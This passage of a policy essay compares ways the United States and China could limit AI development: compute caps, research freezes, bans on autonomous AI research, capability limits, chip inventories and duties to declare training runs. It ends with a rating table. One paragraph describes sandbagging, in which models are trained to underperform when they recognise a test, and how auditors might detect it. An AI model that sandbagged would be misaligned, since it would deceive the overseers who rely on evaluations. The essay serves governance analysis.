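- A developer could submit its code with the best parts switched off.
- Loss measures only pre-training, and much recent progress came afterwards.

The limit would become less clear and harder to observe. An analyst can estimate operations from a power station's output and a satellite image, but cannot estimate the code's efficiency from them. Inspectors could prevent some cheating by running the test on site with the code the laboratory was about to use, but they would see one of the laboratory's most valuable secrets.

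American officials considered similar ideas for supercomputers. GAO lists a proposal to tie the limit to a standard speed test. Some industry representatives replied that companies would never agree on a test, and that designers would get around any test the government chose. Other proposals were to set the limit at a multiple of the speed of chips that had entered mass production in the past six months, or to require a licence for any machine fast enough to join the list of the top 500. These last two would have updated automatically from outside data, without a committee's approval. But one official objected that sales figures have nothing to do with national security, and none of the three ideas solved the problem of clusters.

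An automatic index for AI could use models that anyone can download. Each year the cap would fall by the same factor as the training compute those models needed to reach a fixed score. Both governments could check the calculation, but the index would lag behind secret methods, and a government could slow it by telling its companies to stop publishing. Chinese companies release many of the strongest open models, so Beijing would have a lot of influence over an American limit.

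### Freezing the algorithms

The MIRI draft tries to stop the drift at its source. Under Article VIII, the parties would ban or monitor research that could make general-purpose models much more capable or cheaper to train. A division of the technical body, with a representative from each party, would decide which projects to ban. The same body would keep a list of approved training techniques, and runs above 10^22 operations could use nothing else. Developers would submit their code and data before starting such a run. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, and either could refuse. (In the website version, 30 days of silence counts as approval.)

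Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it necessary because progress can come in jumps as well as steadily. By the estimate they cite, the transformer alone cut the compute needed for training 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A schedule of cuts could not anticipate an invention like that.

Officials would check on the researchers by interviewing them, tracking where they worked and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They point to American nuclear law, which since 1946 has treated weapons information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, and to the export rules that restricted cryptography until 1996. The cryptography rules are not an encouraging precedent, since the encryption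 program PGP spread abroad soon after its release in 1991.

Nuclear secrets are also easier to contain than algorithms, because a state that learns how to build a bomb still needs uranium or plutonium. A better training method can fit in a short paper, and anyone can test it on a few chips. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun make their improvements on eight H100s.

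AI systems make the problem worse. When MIRI published the draft in 2025, it judged that existing models were not obviously able to speed up dangerous research much, so inspectors could concentrate on training. METR has found that AI has since sped up research at Anthropic considerably. Interviews with human researchers would miss work that models did, so inspectors would have to monitor the models' work too, which MIRI warns could become impossible as models improve.

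The rule against methods invented after the treaty has one advantage over any numerical limit. Like "no gas", it marks a difference in kind rather than degree. But laboratories keep many methods secret, so outsiders don't know which ones existed when the treaty began. To get a secret method onto the approved list, a laboratory would have to show it to officials from the rival country. If it kept the method secret, it could not legally use it in a large training run. Both governments would probably sign the treaty while holding undeclared methods in reserve.

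China would also object to Article VIII's restrictions on research into faster AI chips and better ways to manufacture them. Huawei makes only a few per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia, so the restrictions would preserve the largest American advantage. The United States could offer to sell China chips in compensation, but China would then depend on American goodwill.

The restrictions could help even if they worked imperfectly. If they slowed efficiency gains from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, efficiency would take 5.7 years to grow tenfold instead of 2.1, and the governments could cut the cap much less often.

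### Whether a rule for change could itself be obvious

Rivals can converge on a rate of change as well as a fixed number. In 1975 Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of components on a chip would double about every two years, and for decades competing chip companies and their suppliers planned around that rate because each expected the others to do so. They also made money by keeping up, whereas companies under a falling cap would lose money.

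Dividing the limit by ten every two years would keep some of the advantages of a fixed limit. The limit would always be a round number, and leaders could explain the rule in a sentence. The rate is equivalent to 3.2-fold a year, close to the threefold gain that experts most often cite, and would be easier to defend than a committee's latest figure. But negotiators would have to agree on a starting point, the size of the cuts and the interval between them, whereas a fixed limit needs only one number. A government that expected tenfold gains each year would ask for a tenfold cut every year, which is just as simple a rule.

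Repeated tenfold cuts would also soon take the limit below what inspectors can monitor. Starting from 10^26, the second cut reaches 10^24, and a site too small for satellites to pick out can finish a run of that size in a month. Without much better inspections, the two governments could probably rely on the rule for only one cut. If they announced at the start that the cuts would end there, what the fixed number allows would start to drift again.

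## Other lines the two states could draw

A fixed compute limit allows more capable models every year, and a limit lowered to compensate soon reaches runs too small for inspectors to monitor. The United States and China might do better to limit something other than the size of a training run, and researchers have proposed several alternatives.

### Banning fully autonomous research

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) single out an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved. They expect no great power would let a rival complete one, because the winner might dominate everyone else. Each state would therefore threaten to sabotage the other's project, escalating from covert interference through open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the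 mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

Like a ban on poison gas, a ban on AI research without people would prohibit a kind of activity instead of limiting an amount. Better algorithms would not weaken it, since research that runs itself would be as alarming in 2030 as today. But laboratories automate research gradually. A researcher who approves every experiment may later approve a batch each morning, then a plan each month. AI already speeds up research at companies such as Anthropic, and nobody can say exactly when assistance would become autonomy.

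A state could approach a line against automated AI research in small steps, none large enough to justify a response, which critics call salami slicing. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrast this with a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable and visible in time to react. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that the line comes very late. A laboratory that has automated its programming may be a short step from automating its research, so a rival would have to notice the change and act almost at once. AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided over red lines for autonomous research, and even supporters saw problems. One said that the more concrete a line becomes, the less it relates to the danger behind it.

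A rival would also struggle to see the research happening. Suppose 10,000 AI researchers each write 50 tokens a second, using a model with a trillion parameters. At two operations per parameter per token, that takes 10^18 operations a second, or about 2,500 H100s at 40% of peak speed. Such a site would draw roughly 3 megawatts, well below what satellites reliably pick out. (The experiments would need many more chips, but laboratories already run experiments.)

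Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive, but rivals still seem unwilling to test the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to disrupt it, and think governments could clarify the line through regular talks. If talks failed, a state could use a small act of sabotage to signal that the other side had gone too far.

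This answer is good for threats but weaker for reciprocal limits. Everyone would notice a cyberattack that shut down the American power grid, whereas a laboratory might remove its last human researcher without anyone outside knowing. A government that wants to keep its side of a bargain also needs to know what the bargain requires. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that finer limits depend on inspections, and they expect the threat of sabotage to push states into allowing them. MIRI finds that circular, since a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't detect without inspections.

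The threat of sabotage also has problems. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, according to MIRI, and a developer can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. If laboratories became very hard to sabotage, states would be left threatening missile strikes, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes as dangerously unstable. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a roughly 25% chance that sabotage or the threat of it delays American AI by at least six months. That is the product of three guesses: a 70% chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that it would then act, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down.

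### A compute number as the tripwire

MIRI suggests drawing the line earlier, at something easier to monitor, such as advanced chip production or the concentration of computing power in data centres. A fixed limit on training compute would be another early line. One interviewed researcher described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", and a compute limit fits that description better than a ban on autonomous research does.

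A fixed compute limit would make salami slicing harder, though Delaney notes that a state could also enlarge its training runs and chip stocks gradually. If both states set the limit at 10^26 operations, a run of 10^27 would clearly breach it. Smaller excesses would be less clear, because outside estimates are accurate only to within about a factor of two.

The first condition on MIRI's checklist for deterrence is that nobody can do the forbidden thing without crossing the line. A training-compute limit fails this condition because a laboratory could stay under it by training a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, then improve the model and set thousands of copies to work on research. The limit would also catch harmless projects. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes American analysts who see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service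 and mistake it for a rush to build superintelligence. Analysts could also underestimate progress, as when DeepSeek's R1 model surprised Washington in January 2025 by doing so much with relatively little compute.

Either error is tolerable if the response is a request for an explanation, but not if it is a missile strike. Few leaders would believe that a rival would risk war over a run merely because it used too many operations. A compute limit could still work at the lowest level of escalation, much like a reporting trigger. A government that crossed it would have to explain itself, and a refusal would give the other side grounds for concern.

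### Limits on what a model can do

A limit on capability would deal with drift directly, because it would apply to the ability that both governments fear. Developers could still use better algorithms, distillation or longer answers, but not to exceed a set level of ability. Chinese models are only about seven months behind American ones, so a limit just above the best current American score might bind both countries within about a year, whereas a compute cap of 10^26 would probably not bind China before 2028.

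Nobody can be sure before training whether a planned model will break a limit on abilities. MIRI notes that developers cannot predict abilities well even in a narrow field. Testers could examine the model at intervals during training and stop the run at the limit, but the results depend on how many tokens they allow, as the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests showed. The same model could pass under one token budget and fail under another. By the time a model fails, it also already exists and is easy to copy.

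Developers could also cheat by training a model to do badly when it recognises a test, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, suggests keeping some tests private, giving models extra training on the tested skill to draw out hidden ability, and having AI auditors search a company's research for signs that it trained a model to underperform. These methods might work on an American company that has to admit auditors. But as rivals, China and the United States would each need access to the other's unreleased models before trusting the scores.

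The same proposal includes a simpler rule that only models that finished training at least nine months earlier may help with AI research. A date is easier to agree on than a score, and the rule slows progress most when progress is fastest. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development should also object less, since they would expect to lose little by it. But auditors would still have to decide what counts as helping with research, and when companies keep training a model after release, its finishing date would be open to dispute.

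The AI Futures Project's preferred final arrangement would limit risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover, and the government might require each company to keep its estimate below, say, 1% a month. The group admits that these estimates are subjective and that companies would press the assessors to lower them. Two rival governments would find it even harder to agree on the figures, because nobody can check them.

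### Controlling the chips

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario, the United States and China would first jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones through customer records, and move them all to declared data centres that the other side could audit. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group estimates investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips. Both countries would then train models under a ceiling on capability, which they would raise together.

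A rule that chips must be kept at declared sites would be clearer than any limit on operations, because a chip is either at a declared site or it isn't. It would also cover experiments and inference, which a training cap misses. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise an interview in which Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that the initial verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that verification would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. He thought a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open projects.

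If China hid 1.5% of a stock of 2 million H100-equivalents, it would still have 30,000 chips, enough for a run of 10^26 operations in a little over three months. The AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project of this relative size would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid progress driven by AI doing its own research. So a chip agreement could leave a country able to break a compute cap in secret but not to overtake its rival. But Alexander acknowledges that uncounted chips become more dangerous as chips and algorithms improve.

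The declared chips create another danger, because the plan slows progress in algorithms while the world keeps building data centres. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that computing power would be about 100 times greater by 2033 and 10,000 times greater by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040.

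The plan would make the chips easy to destroy. The United States would put its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Chips would also stop working without regular messages from the other country. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat to destroy the other's data centres. Nuclear deterrence keeps the peace as long as neither side strikes, but under this plan, if the United States broke the deal, China would have to strike knowing that it would lose its own data centres in return, and much of its economy with them.

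Forethought proposes that the two governments initially stop building chips and factories and let software improve slowly. They would then have fewer chips to race with if the deal failed, and could easily switch to building chips later. But progress would come mainly from algorithms, which are much harder to inspect than data centres.

Other critics doubt that the two governments would sign. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Washington would reject the terms that would attract China, such as open research and time to catch up, and that verification can't fix an unacceptable division of benefits. Friedman also notes that the plan's own analysis gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. A forum critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, points out that the plan has no procedure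 for deciding which research to ban. In the scenario, the two presidents settle one such dispute by shouting and threatening each other. The plan's side replied that it would welcome a better procedure, and that open research plus mutual vulnerability would improve on the present even without one.

These objections mostly concern the capability ceiling and the hostage data centres. The chip inventory depends on neither, and would help the governments enforce almost any other limit.

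### Dividing up the compute

The AI Futures Project's August proposal would also limit how companies use their chips. It was written for American companies, but the group thinks a similar arrangement could work internationally. Companies would spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for making models better. (In the interview, Kokotajlo mentioned a looser split, with 80% for customers and 20% for research and development.)

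Regulators would find it hard to tell safety research from work that improves models, so the proposal requires companies to publish their safety research. A company that used the 25% safety share to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors. The group would start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it once the publication rules worked.

Limiting each country to a fixed share of its chips would restrict experiments as well as the final training run, which answers one objection to a cap on single runs. But equal percentages would preserve the gap between the two countries. With 14 million H100-equivalents in the United States and 2 million in China, 5% is 700,000 chips for the United States and 100,000 for China. The United States could complete 10^26 operations every four days, and China every 29 days. The same 5% would also allow larger runs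 each year as both countries added chips.

To stop a company from having an outside customer generate training data and sell it back, the proposal would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' exchanges. A state could evade this rule more easily because it can control both the laboratory and the customer. If a Chinese or American intelligence agency rented 70% of a company's chips, inspectors would have to find out what the agency was doing with them, which it would be very reluctant to show. The group expects that an international version would need more transparency and sturdier equipment.

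### A duty to declare large runs

Daley keeps the compute threshold but would allow training runs of any size above it, as long as each country declared them in advance and let a jointly run technical office monitor them. The office would receive records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories and ask for access if the two did not match.

An agreement only to declare training runs would be easier for both states to accept than a cap, because neither would have to give up a model. A laboratory would also gain less by cheating, since it could legally train the same model openly and secrecy would add only surprise. In the repeated game described earlier, suppose mutual warning is worth 1.5 a period, having no agreement is worth 1, and a state that hides its runs while the other declares gets 1.8. With δ at 0.9, the agreement survives if each side discovers a breach within nine periods,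 compared with six in the earlier example of a cap. These values are also invented, but they show why a modest agreement can sometimes survive slower detection than an ambitious one.

Disputes over how to count compute would also matter less, because a developer unsure whether its total exceeded the threshold could declare the run anyway. Under a cap, the outcome of such a dispute would determine whether the model was allowed at all.

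Drift would still weaken the agreement, since a growing number of capable models would fall below the threshold and go undeclared. But if the threshold were lowered from 10^26 to 10^25, laboratories would have to file more reports and give up some secrecy, but could still train their largest models, so a government would have less reason to block the change. Both countries also already have models to declare at 10^25. Daley accepts that the threshold would only be a warning sign, and that what the two states monitor would have to change with the technology.

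Daley writes that inspectors must also discover a secret run before the laboratory copies the model, or the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning. He therefore wants monitoring during training, a fast way to challenge suspicious activity, and graduated penalties, such as closer inspection or loss of access to the other country's market. Friedman, who thinks Plan A is unrealistic, also lists reciprocal notifications among the steps worth trying, along with access to declared civilian data centres and concessions that either side could reverse.

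A leading state would still refuse Daley's bargain if it thought its lead could become permanent. The bargain assumes that neither side expects a small lead to last, and that both would rather avoid an emergency race to catch up than keep their runs secret. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writing that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". An American president who believed this would see a declaration as a gift to China. In the game above, if hiding a run were worth 5 a period instead of 1.8, the agreement would survive a delay of only one period.

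Threats of sabotage would make a state more likely to refuse to declare its training runs, since a declaration would reveal which data centre to attack. The two governments would probably have to promise not to attack declared runs, and the United States would have to believe Beijing's promise. A leading state has more reason to accept if it expects its rival to catch up anyway or worries about what a rival's model might do, because it would learn about a model like DeepSeek-R1 before its release.

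The table compares these lines as limits that the United States and China might adopt now. The ratings are judgements.

| Line | Prominence | Clarity | Observability | Two-sidedness | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap of 10^26 operations | Fair: familiar, but 10^25 is just as round | Fair, with a crude counting rule | Fair: large sites are visible, their work is not | Poor: restrains only the United States for now | Poor: better algorithms erode it within a few years |
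| Ban on fully autonomous AI research | Good: a difference in kind | Poor: laboratories approach it gradually | Poor | Fair: the leader gives up more | Good |
| Cap on measured capability | Poor: one score among many | Fair: depends on the test and its budget | Poor: needs access to unreleased models | Good, if set just above the best current models | Fair: tests need replacing |
| All AI chips at declared sites | Good: "all" is an obvious stopping point | Good | Fair: a small share stays hidden | Fair: both open their sites, but China gains more | Fair: hidden chips become more dangerous |
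| Fixed shares of compute | Fair: many round percentages | Poor: a state can be its own customer | Poor without inspectors on site | Fair: equal shares keep the American lead | Fair: the same share buys more each year |
| Duty to declare runs above 10^25 | Fair: familiar from EU law | Good: developers can declare doubtful cases | Fair: cheating also pays less | Good, unless the leader expects a permanent lead | Fair: easier to lower than a cap |
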